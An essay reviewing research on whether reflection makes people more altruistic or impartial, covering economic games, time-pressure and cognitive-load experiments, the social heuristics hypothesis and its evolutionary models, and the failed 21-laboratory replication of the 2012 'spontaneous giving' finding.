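# Does reflection make people more or less altruistic?

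## What altruism, impartiality and reflection mean, and how they are tested

Psychologists, behavioural economists and moral philosophers all study whether reflection makes people more altruistic. Psychologists and economists run experiments in which they give volunteers real money, hurry some of them, slow others down, and measure how much each group gives away. Philosophers start from the idea that a person's considered values, the ones that would survive long and careful thinking, deserve more authority than first reactions.

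Reflection could make people more or less altruistic, depending on which impulses it restrains. Someone walking past a beggar might think about it and turn back with a coin, or might reach for a coin and then remember the rent. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, writes that either people must inhibit selfish urges to cooperate, or self-interest constrains their cooperative impulses. According to Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Moore and Loewenstein hold that self-interest is the fast response and that people need reflection to understand what they owe others, while the social heuristics hypothesis holds that people are generous by habit and selfish after reflection. Reflection may also mostly supply reasons for what a person was going to do anyway, which is close to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view of moral judgement.

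Even a clear result about giving would not show whether reflection makes people more impartial or brings them closer to agreement. A person might give more after thinking but give all of it to family, and two people might both think hard and end up further apart than before.

### Altruism, cooperation and impartial concern

Experimenters measure altruism as giving something up to benefit someone else with no expected return. Philosophers more often use the word for a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* distinguishes a strong sense, in which a person acts despite expecting to lose by it, from a weak sense, in which the other person's good is at least part of the motive. Someone too ill to use a theatre ticket who rings the box office so that a stranger can have the seat acts from a purely altruistic motive but sacrifices nothing. An experiment on giving would not count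 this person as altruistic, but it would count a participant who gave only to look good to the experimenter. Experiments record what people give up and who gains, and researchers have to infer the motive.

Cooperation means giving something up to benefit a group one belongs to, when others face the same choice. "Prosocial behaviour" is a wider term that covers both altruism and cooperation. In everyday life, cooperation often benefits the person who cooperates. A trader who gives a customer full measure so that the customer will come back next week is cooperating, but she is not being altruistic, because she expects to gain from it. She is not being impartial either if she would short-change a tourist.

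Impartial concern means giving equal weight to equal interests, no matter whose they are or how near or distant those people are. Altruism and impartiality can each occur without the other. A parent who gives up everything for one child is extremely altruistic but favors that child over everyone else. An official who divides a relief fund strictly by need is impartial but gives up nothing of her own.

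Impartiality also needs a reference group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts the philosopher Bernard Gert's view that a person is impartial only in some respect and with regard to some group. A mother of five may be impartial among her own children in the care she gives them, while putting all five ahead of other people's children. Asking whether reflection makes her "more impartial" therefore means asking about a particular boundary, such as the one around her family or her country.

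Philosophers disagree about how much impartiality morality demands. Suppose a lifeguard can swim north to a small group that includes a friend, or south to a larger group of strangers. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the total good they produce, take the demanding view that equal interests get equal weight, so the friendship must count for nothing. On a weaker reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, impartiality requires only that the same rule apply to every lifeguard, and that rule might let friendship count. Many philosophers think a parent's partiality is admirable or even obligatory, so they would not conclude that reflection had failed if it left that partiality in place.

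### Three meanings of reflection

In most experiments, reflection means spending more time or effort on a single choice. This is usually called deliberation, the slow, effortful weighing of a choice over seconds or minutes. It is contrasted with intuition, which is fast and effortless and produces a response without weighing reasons.

People also reflect when they encounter arguments, for instance by reading a case for helping distant strangers or taking an ethics course. Unlike a ten-second wait, an argument gives them something new to think about.

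Idealised reflection is the hypothetical thinking a person would do with full information, ample time and no reasoning errors. Nobody has done it, so experiments can't observe it directly, but some proposals depend on it. One is coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want after such thinking. A similar, older idea in moral philosophy is the ideal observer, whose judgements some philosophers take to define what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists generally stipulate that this observer knows all the relevant non-moral facts, and commonly that the observer makes no mistakes in reasoning. Roderick Firth added that the observer has no particular interests and no emotions. Firth's observer is therefore impartial by definition, and can't serve as evidence that good thinking leads to impartiality. Whether idealised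 reflection would make people impartial remains an open question, because its definition doesn't assume impartiality.

Reflectiveness can also be a trait. Psychologists often measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers have to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) gave 652 people a five-item version of the test and also timed their decisions about sharing money. They rightly treated the two as separate measures, because a high score indicates that someone tends to check their first answers, but not how an extra minute of thought would affect their generosity.

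### The games

Experimenters mostly use one-shot games, which strangers play once and anonymously so that no one can reward or punish them later. In the simplest, the dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who starts with nothing and has no say. A purely self-interested dictator keeps everything. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, cites a pooled analysis of 616 such experiments in which dictators gave 28.3% of the sum on average, with peaks at nothing and half. In a common variant, the recipient is a charity.

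The prisoner's dilemma tests cooperation. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost *c* so that the other receives a larger benefit *b*. If the cost is 10 cents and the benefit is 30, each player gains 20 cents when both pay, and nothing changes when neither does. If only one pays, that player loses 10 cents and the other gains 30. Each player is 10 cents better off keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both keep it than if they both pay.

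The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Four players hold 40 cents each and choose how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each cent given thus becomes two cents, of which half a cent returns to the giver and one and a half cents go to the other three together. In general, a player who starts with *e* and contributes *c*ᵢ ends with

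$$p_i = e - c_i + m(c_1 + \dots + c_N),$$

where *m*, the return to each player on every cent in the pool, is here 0.5. The dilemma exists whenever *m* lies between 1/*N* and 1. If all four give everything, each leaves with 80 cents; if nobody gives, each leaves with 40. A lone contributor of the full 40 cents ends with 20 while the others have 60. A lone hold-out among three full contributors walks away with 100.

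A contribution to the pool is harder to interpret than a gift in the dictator game, because the contributor may care about the others, like to see the total grow, or feel obliged to match what the others will probably contribute. Capraro reports that people who give in the dictator game typically cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but that people who cooperate do not reliably give.

The distribution game that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used removes some of this ambiguity. One player chooses among three ways of dividing 96 points among four people, so the total never changes and nobody has to guess what anyone else will do. Moving from the most selfish division to the most equal one costs the chooser six points, worth €0.18. Stakes this small remain a reason to be cautious about generosity measured in the laboratory. Another limitation is that the recipient in the standard games is an anonymous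 stranger. These games measure how much people give, but experimenters have to vary the recipient to learn whom people favour.

### Fast and slow thinking

Nearly all the experiments rest on dual-process theories, which hold that choices come from the interplay of intuition and deliberation. In the version Capraro adopts, fast, autonomous processes produce a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. In some newer models, two competing intuitive responses arise at the same time, and deliberation settles any conflict between them. If that were true of giving, the generous and selfish impulses could both be intuitive, and it would make little sense to ask which comes first.

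Researchers disagree about how fast intuition is. Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, point out that some researchers use "intuition" to mean an automatic, unconscious response, possibly under a second long, while others mean the quick, conscious use of a rule of thumb, which takes longer. A ten-second deadline suits the rule of thumb but is far too long for the automatic response.

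Speed is a poor sign of intuition, because people answer quickly when a choice is easy for them, whichever way they lean. Tinghög and colleagues describe one study of 1,508 people in which faster dictators gave more, and another of 74 in which faster choosers were more selfish. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to conditions meant to change how much they think.

### How experimenters change the amount of thought

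Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, tested whether these conditions work. They assigned 3,667 people in the United Kingdom to 18 conditions and scored them on five reasoning problems, most of which had a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball problem. Because the study measured correct reasoning and involved no giving, it can show whether a technique changes how people think, but not how that change affects their generosity.

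In experiments on **time pressure and delay**, one group must answer before a deadline and another must wait before answering. In Tinghög and colleagues' charity games, the hurried group had seven seconds to choose between keeping a sum ($2.50 in the American sample) and giving it to an organisation such as UNICEF, while the other group could not answer until seven seconds had passed. But people may already have decided while reading the instructions, which experimenters usually leave untimed so that everyone understands the game.

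The more damaging problem is that many participants don't comply with the time limits. An experimenter can enforce a delay by hiding the submit button, but cannot make anyone answer in time. Isler and Yilmaz found average compliance of 62.6% with a ten-second limit and 30% with a five-second one. Excluding people who answer late can create a false effect. If half of all participants decide quickly and give 60 cents on average, the other half decide slowly and give 40, and the deadline affects nobody's behavior, then the hurried group and the comparison group both average 50 cents. Removing the slow half from the hurried group alone raises its average to 60, so haste appears to cause generosity. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping every participant in the assigned group, whether or not they complied. This makes the comparison fair but dilutes any real effect, since many people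 in the hurried group did not answer quickly.

Delays also have a weakness as a method, because they may not make people reflect more. Isler and Yilmaz found that people made to wait ten or twenty seconds had about the same reasoning scores as the control group. Deadlines did lower scores, by 0.38 standard deviations with a ten-second limit and 0.46 with a five-second limit, but partly because they caused plain mistakes as well as intuitive ones. So when a hurried group differs from a delayed group, the most likely explanation is that the deadline reduced reflection, and there is little reason to assume that the delay increased it.

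**Cognitive load** experiments have participants hold something in memory while they choose, which leaves less capacity for deliberation. In one experiment, Tinghög and colleagues had some people remember sequences like 7584930 and others remember sequences like 112. Load can only reduce deliberation, and the memory task may interfere with the decision in ways unrelated to intuition. In the Isler and Yilmaz study, load had a small effect on reasoning, about 0.2 standard deviations.

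**Depletion** studies give participants a demanding task before the decision being studied. Participants might watch a seven-minute silent video while forcing themselves to ignore words on the screen. In theory, this leaves them with less self-control, so they act more on impulse. Capraro cites meta-analyses, which pool many studies, suggesting that the depletion effect may be zero after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Defenders of the theory reply that some of the pooled studies included no check that the task had depleted anyone. Until that dispute is resolved, a null result from a depletion study is almost impossible to interpret.

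**Priming and instruction.** Some experimenters ask people to write about a time when intuition, or careful reasoning, served them well, while others tell them to rely on emotion or on reason. Participants may guess what an "emotional" or a "rational" person would do with the money and act the part. Isler and Yilmaz found that neither the writing tasks nor the instruction to use reason changed how much people reasoned, yet people told to use reason reported relying on it far more. The instruction to use emotion lowered reasoning scores by about half a standard deviation, so it probably both changes thinking and invites role-play. This matters because when Kvarven and Strømland (2020) pooled experiments on cooperation, the overall effect of intuition depended entirely on six that used this kind of instruction.

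In a **two-response design**, each participant chooses twice, first quickly and then with time to think, so the experimenter can see whether individuals change their minds. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021), dictators chose within four seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then chose again with no time limit. The two choices matched in about 82% of trials. Slightly more of the changes were towards the fairer split (8.8% of trials) than towards the selfish one (7.6%).

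However, people may stick to their first answer just to look consistent. To check for this, Bago and colleagues had a separate group answer only once, without any limit. That group chose selfishly 43.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the final answers in the two-response group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison group had 82 people, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect of wanting to look consistent.

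A few techniques in the Isler and Yilmaz study raised reasoning scores above the control group's. The most effective was a training exercise in which people answered three trick questions, read explanations of the biases behind the wrong answers and wrote down what they had learned. It raised scores by 0.58 standard deviations. A shorter version, which gave only the correct answers and involved no writing, raised them by 0.31. Asking people to justify each answer, or paying them for correct ones, helped a little. These last two methods are harder to apply to generosity, because there is no correct gift to pay for, and having to explain in writing why they kept the money gives people a reason to give some away even if they haven't thought harder.

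## The theory that cooperation is a habit and deliberation corrects it

Many experiments that use these techniques were designed to test the social heuristics hypothesis, which the psychologist David Rand and colleagues proposed in 2014. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported that hurried people contributed more to a common pool.

The trader who gives full measure to keep her customers illustrates each premise of the hypothesis. People usually benefit from cooperating in daily life. The trader's customers come back, talk to each other and go elsewhere if she cheats them. Behavior that usually benefits people becomes a habit, so after some years she no longer weighs up whether to be honest. Habits carry over to unfamiliar situations, so she gives a tourist full measure too. But if she stops to think, she may notice that the tourist leaves tomorrow and that she would lose no business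 by short-changing him.

*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) argues that most participants in anonymous computer games live in Western communities where cheats lose friends and business, and that they bring their habits of cooperation to the games, where cheating has no such consequences. It cites an experiment in which Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such habits in the laboratory. Some participants played long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperating was profitable, and others played short ones, in which it wasn't. This experience affected how they then behaved in one-shot anonymous games, but only if they tended to rely on rules of thumb.

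Cooperation is not a habit for everyone. A person whose neighbours mostly cheat would lose by cooperating with them, and so should develop a selfish habit. Thinking about a one-shot game gives that person no reason to change, because selfishness is also the better strategy there.

### Bear and Rand's model

Adam Bear and Rand turned the argument into an evolutionary model in 2016, and *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) builds a more general model on it. Simulated agents meet in pairs. With probability 1 − *p* they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs the agent *c* and gives the partner *b*, so defecting earns more. With probability *p* the encounter has future consequences, for example because the two will meet again. Two cooperators then earn *b* − *c* each. If only one cooperates, both earn nothing, because the cooperator soon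 stops and the defector has no one left to exploit. Cooperating in these encounters therefore earns more than defecting, as long as the partner cooperates too.

An agent acting on intuition can't tell which kind of encounter it is in. It can find out by deliberating, but that takes time and attention, in amounts that vary at random from one encounter to the next.

For an agent that cooperates by habit, deliberating is useless if the encounter turns out to be repeated, since the agent will cooperate anyway. If the encounter turns out to be one-shot, the agent switches to defection and saves *c*. One-shot encounters come up with probability 1 − *p*, so the average saving, and the most the agent should pay to deliberate, is

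$$T = c(1-p).$$

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. The agent deliberates if doing so costs 0.3 and follows its habit if it costs 0.5. If the cost of deliberating is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent deliberates in 40% of encounters, so it cooperates in all of the repeated encounters and 60% of the one-shot ones. When *p* rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.1 because one-shot encounters are rarer and deliberating is less often useful.

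Whether such an agent can evolve depends on how often encounters are repeated. Habitual cooperation can sustain itself when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, because cooperators then gain more from each other in repeated encounters, *p*(*b* − *c*), than they lose by cooperating in one-shot encounters, *c*(1 − *p*). With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the threshold is *p* = 0.25. But habitual defection can sustain itself at any value of *p*, because an agent surrounded by defectors gains nothing by cooperating.

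To find out which of the two natural selection favours, Bear and colleagues compare their earnings in a population split evenly between them. With the same *b* and *c*, and deliberation costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the habitual cooperator comes out ahead when

$$3p > 2p(1-p) + (1-p)^2.$$

The left side of the inequality is what it gains from other cooperators in repeated encounters. The right side is what it loses by cooperating out of habit in one-shot encounters and what it gives up to deliberate. The inequality holds when *p* is above about 0.30, so a cooperative habit can evolve even when nearly seven in ten encounters are one-shot.

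This switch from habitual defection to habitual cooperation also occurs without random mixing and under different ways of learning. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018), agents played only with their neighbours in a network and copied successful ones. When each agent had few neighbours, cooperators clustered together, and their habit spread at lower values of *p*. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2023), agents instead repeated whatever had given them the highest payoffs. The same switch occurred as *p* rose, but having few neighbours made it harder for cooperation to become established.

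The model is more sensitive to its assumption about the cost of deliberating. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, show that if this cost is distributed differently, evolution can produce agents that defect by habit and use deliberation to switch to cooperation when it benefits them. Suppose that only a fifth of encounters are repeated, and that the cost of deliberating is almost zero nine times in ten and prohibitively high otherwise. In a population of habitual defectors, an agent who deliberates and finds that an encounter is repeated will usually face a partner who has done the same. Deliberating is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.54 per encounter, far more than its usual cost. A habit of cooperating would earn the same 0.54 but lose 0.8 in one-shot encounters.

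Bear and colleagues got a related result when they let intuition respond to cues, such as whether a stranger seems to belong to one's own group. If intuitive judgments of the situation are right three-quarters of the time, agents can evolve to cooperate when an encounter looks repeated and defect when it looks one-shot. Deliberation then corrects both mistaken cooperation and mistaken defection, so it raises cooperation in repeated encounters.

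### What the hypothesis predicts

In its original form, the hypothesis predicts that deliberation lowers cooperation when defecting has the higher payoff, has no effect when cooperating does, and never raises cooperation in a one-shot game. In some later models, deliberation raises cooperation when cooperating has the higher payoff. But deliberation still never leads Jagau and van Veelen's habitual defectors, or the agents that respond to cues, to cooperate in a one-shot game.

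The best evidence against the hypothesis would therefore come from testing the third prediction. The hypothesis would be wrong if deliberation reliably increased cooperation among people who trust others, understand the rules and have never played such games. A finding that deliberation makes no difference on average would be weaker evidence against it, since the hypothesis predicts no effect on people who distrust others or who have learned from earlier experiments that cooperating doesn't pay. These exceptions make the hypothesis harder to refute, so a convincing test has to measure trust and experience as well as generosity.

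### Testing it when generosity pays

Rand and Kraft-Todd ran a test of this kind with 963 Americans, recruited online to play the public goods game. Some groups played with the stakes in the earlier example, 40 cents each and a doubled pool. For others, the experimenters multiplied the pool by six, so each cent contributed returned one and a half cents to the giver, and even a completely selfish player did best by contributing everything. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds. Only 7.2% broke these rules, and the analysis includes them.

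When the pool doubled, time pressure had no detectable effect on average. Hurried participants gave about 1.5 cents less than delayed ones, a difference well within chance and in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. But time pressure raised contributions by 11.7 cents among people who had never played such games and reported above-median trust in those they dealt with every day, which is the group where the hypothesis predicts an effect. Only 34 participants in this group had passed the comprehension questions. An effect of more than a quarter of the endowment, estimated from so few people, is probably exaggerated even if it is real, and Rand and Kraft-Todd call for larger studies.

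In the game where giving everything earned participants the most, time pressure changed contributions by less than a tenth of a cent. This fits the second prediction but is weak evidence for it. The main analysis excluded everyone who misunderstood the payoffs, including the 41% of participants in this game who didn't see that giving everything paid best. The rest gave roughly 37 of their 40 cents, so time pressure had little room to raise contributions. Among trusting newcomers, Rand and Kraft-Todd did find that time pressure had different effects in the two games, even with the excluded participants added back. But time pressure had no average effect in either game, so this difference again depends on a small group.

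They also looked at why experience might matter. Veterans of these games may have acquired a new, selfish habit, or they may have kept the old one and learned not to trust it. If they had acquired a selfish habit, hurried veterans should have given less in the game where giving paid, but they didn't. Veterans also reported slightly less faith in their first feelings about people, averaging 3.70 on a five-point scale against 3.89 for newcomers. Both findings suggest that veterans had learned to distrust the old habit, though the difference in faith is small and comes from a single question.

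### What deliberation means in this theory

An agent in Bear and Rand's model deliberates only to learn whether the encounter will have future consequences. The answer never changes the agent's goal, which is always the larger payoff. When the trader pauses over the tourist, she might realise that he won't be back. She might also think that it would be wrong to cheat him, but the hypothesis doesn't cover that thought.

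The hypothesis predicts that thinking makes people selfish only if we also assume that people who see the situation clearly will pursue their own payoff. Someone who gives because she cares about the recipient still has the same reason to give after learning that nobody will repay her.

Myrseth and Wollbrant make a similar objection to the model itself in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*. An altruist would cooperate in a one-shot encounter even after deliberating. In the model, such an agent earns less than one that sometimes defects, so altruists die out. But they cite evidence that altruists make up a large share of real populations and that people get satisfaction from giving to charity. They conclude that a model in which altruists cannot survive cannot be used to judge whether human cooperation is intuitive.

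I see this more as a limit on the model than a refutation, since habit could explain much of the cooperation between strangers even if some people also give because they care. But it greatly restricts what the experiments can show about reflection. Even if they completely confirmed the hypothesis, they would show only that people give less once they realise that generosity won't be repaid. The hypothesis doesn't predict whether people would give less after asking how much a stranger's interests ought to count.

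### Rival theories

On the self-control view, people's first impulse is selfish, and they have to restrain it to help others. Time pressure and mental load should therefore make people less generous. If they reliably made people more generous in games where giving is costly, that would be strong evidence against the view.

The evidence is mixed. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, people cooperated less when a second task occupied their minds, as the self-control view predicts. But players could punish each other, so cooperating may have been prudent as well as generous, and some versions of Bear and Rand's model also allow deliberation to increase cooperation when cooperating benefits the person who does it. In *Time pressure increases children’s aversion to advantageous inequity*, hurried children were more averse to getting more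 than someone else, which fits the habit theory better than the self-control view.

Researchers have also tried to detect inner conflict directly. Kieslich and Hilbig found that defecting involves more cognitive conflict than cooperating, as one would expect if defectors had to override a cooperative impulse. Critics replied that a theory with the opposite assumptions could predict the same pattern. For instance, someone who is tempted to keep the money, tries to resist and gives in would also feel conflict while defecting.

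Both views might be right about different amounts of thought. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, extreme time pressure and depletion made people more selfish, although milder pressure had seemed to make them more cooperative in earlier work. The proposed explanation is that people need a moment's thought to recognise that a strange game resembles a familiar situation. Without that moment they act selfishly, with a little more time they apply their cooperative habit, and with more still they see that cooperating isn't in their interest. Generosity would then rise and then fall as thinking time increased. Almost any single comparison of fast and slow decisions would fit this curve. A better test would randomly assign people to several deadlines in the same game, from under a second to no limit, and the proposal would fail if generosity only rose or only fell as the deadlines lengthened.

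Capraro keeps Rand's basic idea and extends it to every one-shot game. His version uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In his theory, people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the game in front of them, while people who rely on intuition play an equilibrium of the everyday situation it resembles, which may be repeated and have somewhat different payoffs. In the dictator game, the only equilibrium is to keep everything. But the game might resemble sharing a windfall with a colleague who could have one to share next month, and in that situation generosity can benefit the giver. Deliberation should therefore reduce giving as well as cooperation, and evidence that dictators reliably give more after thinking would count against the theory. The slight shift towards fairness in Bago and colleagues' two-response experiment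 is too small to be strong evidence.

Researchers can also make the general theory fit either generous or selfish intuitions, unless they specify the everyday situation and its equilibrium before they see the data. This is because repeated games usually have many equilibria, including one in which everybody defects forever.

Capraro later replaced this framework with one based on self-preservation. In the newer theory, people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so could put themselves at risk), and dislike ending up with less than others. None of these tendencies is a general impulse to give, so the theory could be right even if time pressure fails to make dictators generous. Evidence that hurried people become more willing to harm others at some risk to themselves, or more content with the smaller share, would count against it.

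## The time-pressure experiments and their replications

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak published ten studies in a *Nature* paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. In the first five, they let people decide at their own pace and compared quick deciders with slow ones. For the first study, they recruited 212 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them play the public goods game with 40 cents each. People who decided faster contributed more, and the other four studies showed the same pattern.

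Quick deciders may differ from slow ones in many other ways, so in the next two studies the researchers controlled how long people took to decide. The first study had 680 participants online, and the second had 211 college students in a laboratory, each with $4 to divide. Some participants had to choose within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. The hurried participants gave more in both studies. In the laboratory, they gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money, or about 61 cents.

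### Dropping the slow participants

Those results left out everyone who had broken the time limit, and about half of the people under time pressure had answered too late. In 2013 Gustav Tinghög and colleagues pointed out, also in *Nature*, that neither experiment showed a statistically significant effect when the late answers were included. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Registered Replication Report* that, with those answers included, the hurried students in the laboratory experiment gave 49.4% of their money and the delayed students 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for that 8.6-point gap runs from −1.8 to 19, so chance could explain it. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that the difference was significant when they combined the two experiments. The 2012 evidence, fairly analysed, was suggestive but weak.

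The exclusions could have created much of the original gap, because they removed slow people from the hurried group and far fewer people from the delayed one. If a share *q* of people meet the deadline, everyone obeys the instruction to wait, and fast people give *d* more than slow people whatever the time limit, dropping the late answers creates a false gap of

$$(1-q)\,d.$$

In the earlier example, where half of the participants were fast and gave 20 cents more than the rest, the gap is ten cents. If only a third of people met the deadline, the gap would be more than 13 cents, so the bias grows as the deadline gets harder to meet. The bias favours the hypothesis only if fast people give more than slow ones, which is what Rand, Greene and Nowak had reported in their first five studies.

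Tinghög and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own, with about 2,500 people in three countries. None of them confirmed the 2012 finding.

### An effect that faded

In 2014 Rand and colleagues responded by pooling every time-pressure experiment on cooperation that they had run over two years, 15 studies with 6,910 decisions in all. Including every study meant they could not be accused of picking the favourable ones. On average, time pressure increased cooperation. But the effect varied a lot between studies, and Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) point out in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* that among Americans on Mechanical Turk it had shrunk since the first study and eventually disappeared.

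Rand's explanation was that the workers had got used to the game. In an April 2013 survey of American workers on Mechanical Turk, the median respondent reported having played ten public goods games. Another explanation is that the first estimate was too high, as first estimates often are, and the later ones were more accurate. Both explanations predict a decline on Mechanical Turk, but they make different predictions about people who have never played such a game. If Rand is right, time pressure should still make newcomers more generous.

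Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester ran five experiments on the same website. In the first, they varied three things at once: whether people played with humans or with computers that contributed at random, whether they knew what the other players had contributed, and whether they had to hurry or wait. The habit theory predicts that haste should raise contributions to a group of humans but not to a group of computers. None of the differences was statistically significant. The time limit was also effective, because only three people missed the deadline and the hurried groups took about four seconds on average.

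It was much weaker as a test of the size of the effect. In the condition closest to the 2012 study, where people played with humans whose contributions they didn't know, hurried participants gave 20.8 of their 40 cents and delayed participants gave 17.1. This gap of nine percentage points is in the predicted direction and about as large as the one in the 2012 laboratory study when all participants are included. But only 68 people were in this condition, so the result is little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

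Other results from this experiment make the contributions hard to interpret. On average, people gave at least as much when their partners were computers and the other players' contributions were unknown (24.1 cents in a hurry and 22.3 cents after a delay). Many may not have understood the game. When Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester asked participants to work out the payoffs in a simple case, only 10% got the answer right, and another 33% got part of the way. The results were similar when the analysis included only these two groups.

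The instructions might explain this result, because they illustrated the payoff rule with an example, which could have made even the hurried participants think. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester therefore copied the 2012 instructions in their next three experiments and brought the procedure closer to the original one step at a time. They replaced a box for typing in the contribution with a slider, then let the delayed participants keep track of the time themselves. They found no significant effect in any of the three. In their last experiment they recruited people without experience of these games and again found no significant effect, which is some evidence against the idea that experience had made the effect disappear. They also excluded participants who broke the time limits, as Rand and colleagues had done, so any selection bias should have made an effect easier to find.

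### Twenty-one laboratories

The largest test was a registered replication, in which many laboratories agree on a method and an analysis before collecting data and publish the result whatever it is. Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen wrote the protocol for repeating the 2012 laboratory study, and Rand supplied the original materials and advised them throughout. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries tested 3,596 people aged 18 to 34, mostly students.

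Each participant received $4 or a similar amount in local money and played the usual public goods game, with a doubled pool, with three others in the room. On the decision screen, hurried participants saw a clock counting down from ten seconds, while delayed participants saw one counting up and an instruction to consider the decision carefully. Rand had suggested the clocks, which the original study didn't use.

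In the main intention-to-treat analysis, hurried participants gave 0.37 percentage points less than delayed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. That interval rules out an effect close to the original 8.6 points. Results from single laboratories ranged from −9.4 to 7.9 points, but 21 samples of this size would vary about that much by chance, so there was little sign that the effect existed in some places and not in others.

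Bouwmeester and colleagues also analysed the data as Rand, Greene and Nowak had, keeping only people who obeyed the time limits. In this analysis, the hurried participants gave 10.37 points more than the delayed ones, compared with 15.31 points more in the original study, so anyone who ran only this analysis would have reported a successful replication.

| | Original laboratory study | 21 laboratories |
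|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who obeyed the time limit | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

Only 34.1% of the hurried participants answered in time, while 92.5% of the delayed participants waited as instructed. Across all the laboratories, hurried participants who met the deadline gave about 69% of their money, and those who missed it gave about 56%. Excluding the late participants therefore raised the hurried group's average from about 61%, which was almost the same as the delayed group's 62%, to about 69%.

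The effect of the exclusions is even clearer in the University of Copenhagen data. With everyone included, the hurried students gave 53.5% of their money and the delayed students gave 61%, so haste seemed to make people less generous. But only 42 of the 107 hurried students had met the deadline. Those 42 gave 73.3%, while the delayed students who had waited long enough gave 60%, so haste now seemed to make people more generous.

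Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that the deadline could have made the people who met it more generous only if it also made the people who missed it less generous, by enough to cancel out the increase. That might happen if the people who missed it panicked at the clock and then thought harder than people who had been told to think. But there's no evidence that anyone did, and the social heuristics hypothesis gives no reason to expect it. A much simpler explanation is that people who decide quickly tend to give more, whether or not anyone hurries them.

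### Rand's objections

Rand replied to the replication in the same journal in 2017. He argued that too few people had met the deadline, that many hadn't understood the game, and that many were used to such experiments. Any of these could hide a real effect.

Only about 34% of the hurried group answered within the ten-second deadline, so comparing whole groups would understate any effect of deciding quickly. In the delayed group, 7.5% answered that quickly, which means the instructions changed the share of quick answers by about 27 percentage points. If answering quickly really added 10.37 points to a person's contribution, and the deadline affected nobody else, the hurried group as a whole should have given about 2.8 points more than the delayed group. That is above the top of the confidence interval, 1.86.

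The study can't rule out a difference of 1.86 points between the whole groups, which by the same arithmetic would correspond to an effect of about seven points among people who decided quickly because of the deadline. So even allowing for low compliance, the results are inconsistent with the original estimate but compatible with a modest effect. The interval also includes the 1.3 points that Rand found in his 2016 meta-analysis for time-pressure studies with everyone included.

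This calculation probably favors the hypothesis too much, because people who missed the deadline still hurried. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the delayed group between 22 and 34. Someone who answers in 12 seconds has missed the deadline but has still had much less time to think than someone who takes 27. The exception was the University of Allahabad in India, where both groups averaged more than 40 seconds, so the experiment there hardly tested the hypothesis.

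Nearly everyone complied in Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first experiment and in Rand and Kraft-Todd's, yet neither showed an average effect. If low compliance were all that hid the effect elsewhere, these two experiments should have shown it clearly.

People who wrongly believe that contributing earns them the most have no selfish reason to hold back, however long they think, so enough of them in a sample would hide the effect of deliberation on everyone else. In the replication, only 2,304 of the 3,596 participants answered the comprehension questions correctly. Even among those who did, hurried participants gave 0.64 points less than delayed ones, a difference that is still close to zero and still in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

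The deadline doesn't seem to have affected who passed the questions, which participants answered after making their choice. About 64% passed in both the hurried group (1,163 of 1,804) and the delayed group (1,141 of 1,792). If the deadline had affected who passed, this analysis could have had the same bias as dropping late answers.

Rand's objection about experience follows from the theory, which predicts that time pressure has little effect on people who have played these games before. The laboratories had tried to recruit newcomers, for example by running the study early in the semester, and 2,000 participants said they had never done anything like it. If experience had eliminated the effect on Mechanical Turk, the effect should still have appeared in this group. The hurried newcomers gave 2.19 points less than the delayed ones.

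Trust made no clear difference either. Rand and Kraft-Todd had found a large effect in their small group of trusting newcomers. In the replication, each step up the trust scale changed the effect of time pressure by −0.14 points (interval −1.38 to 1.09). That analysis included experienced players, so it doesn't repeat theirs exactly. Still, if trust mattered as much as their result suggested, there should have been some sign of it among 3,596 people.

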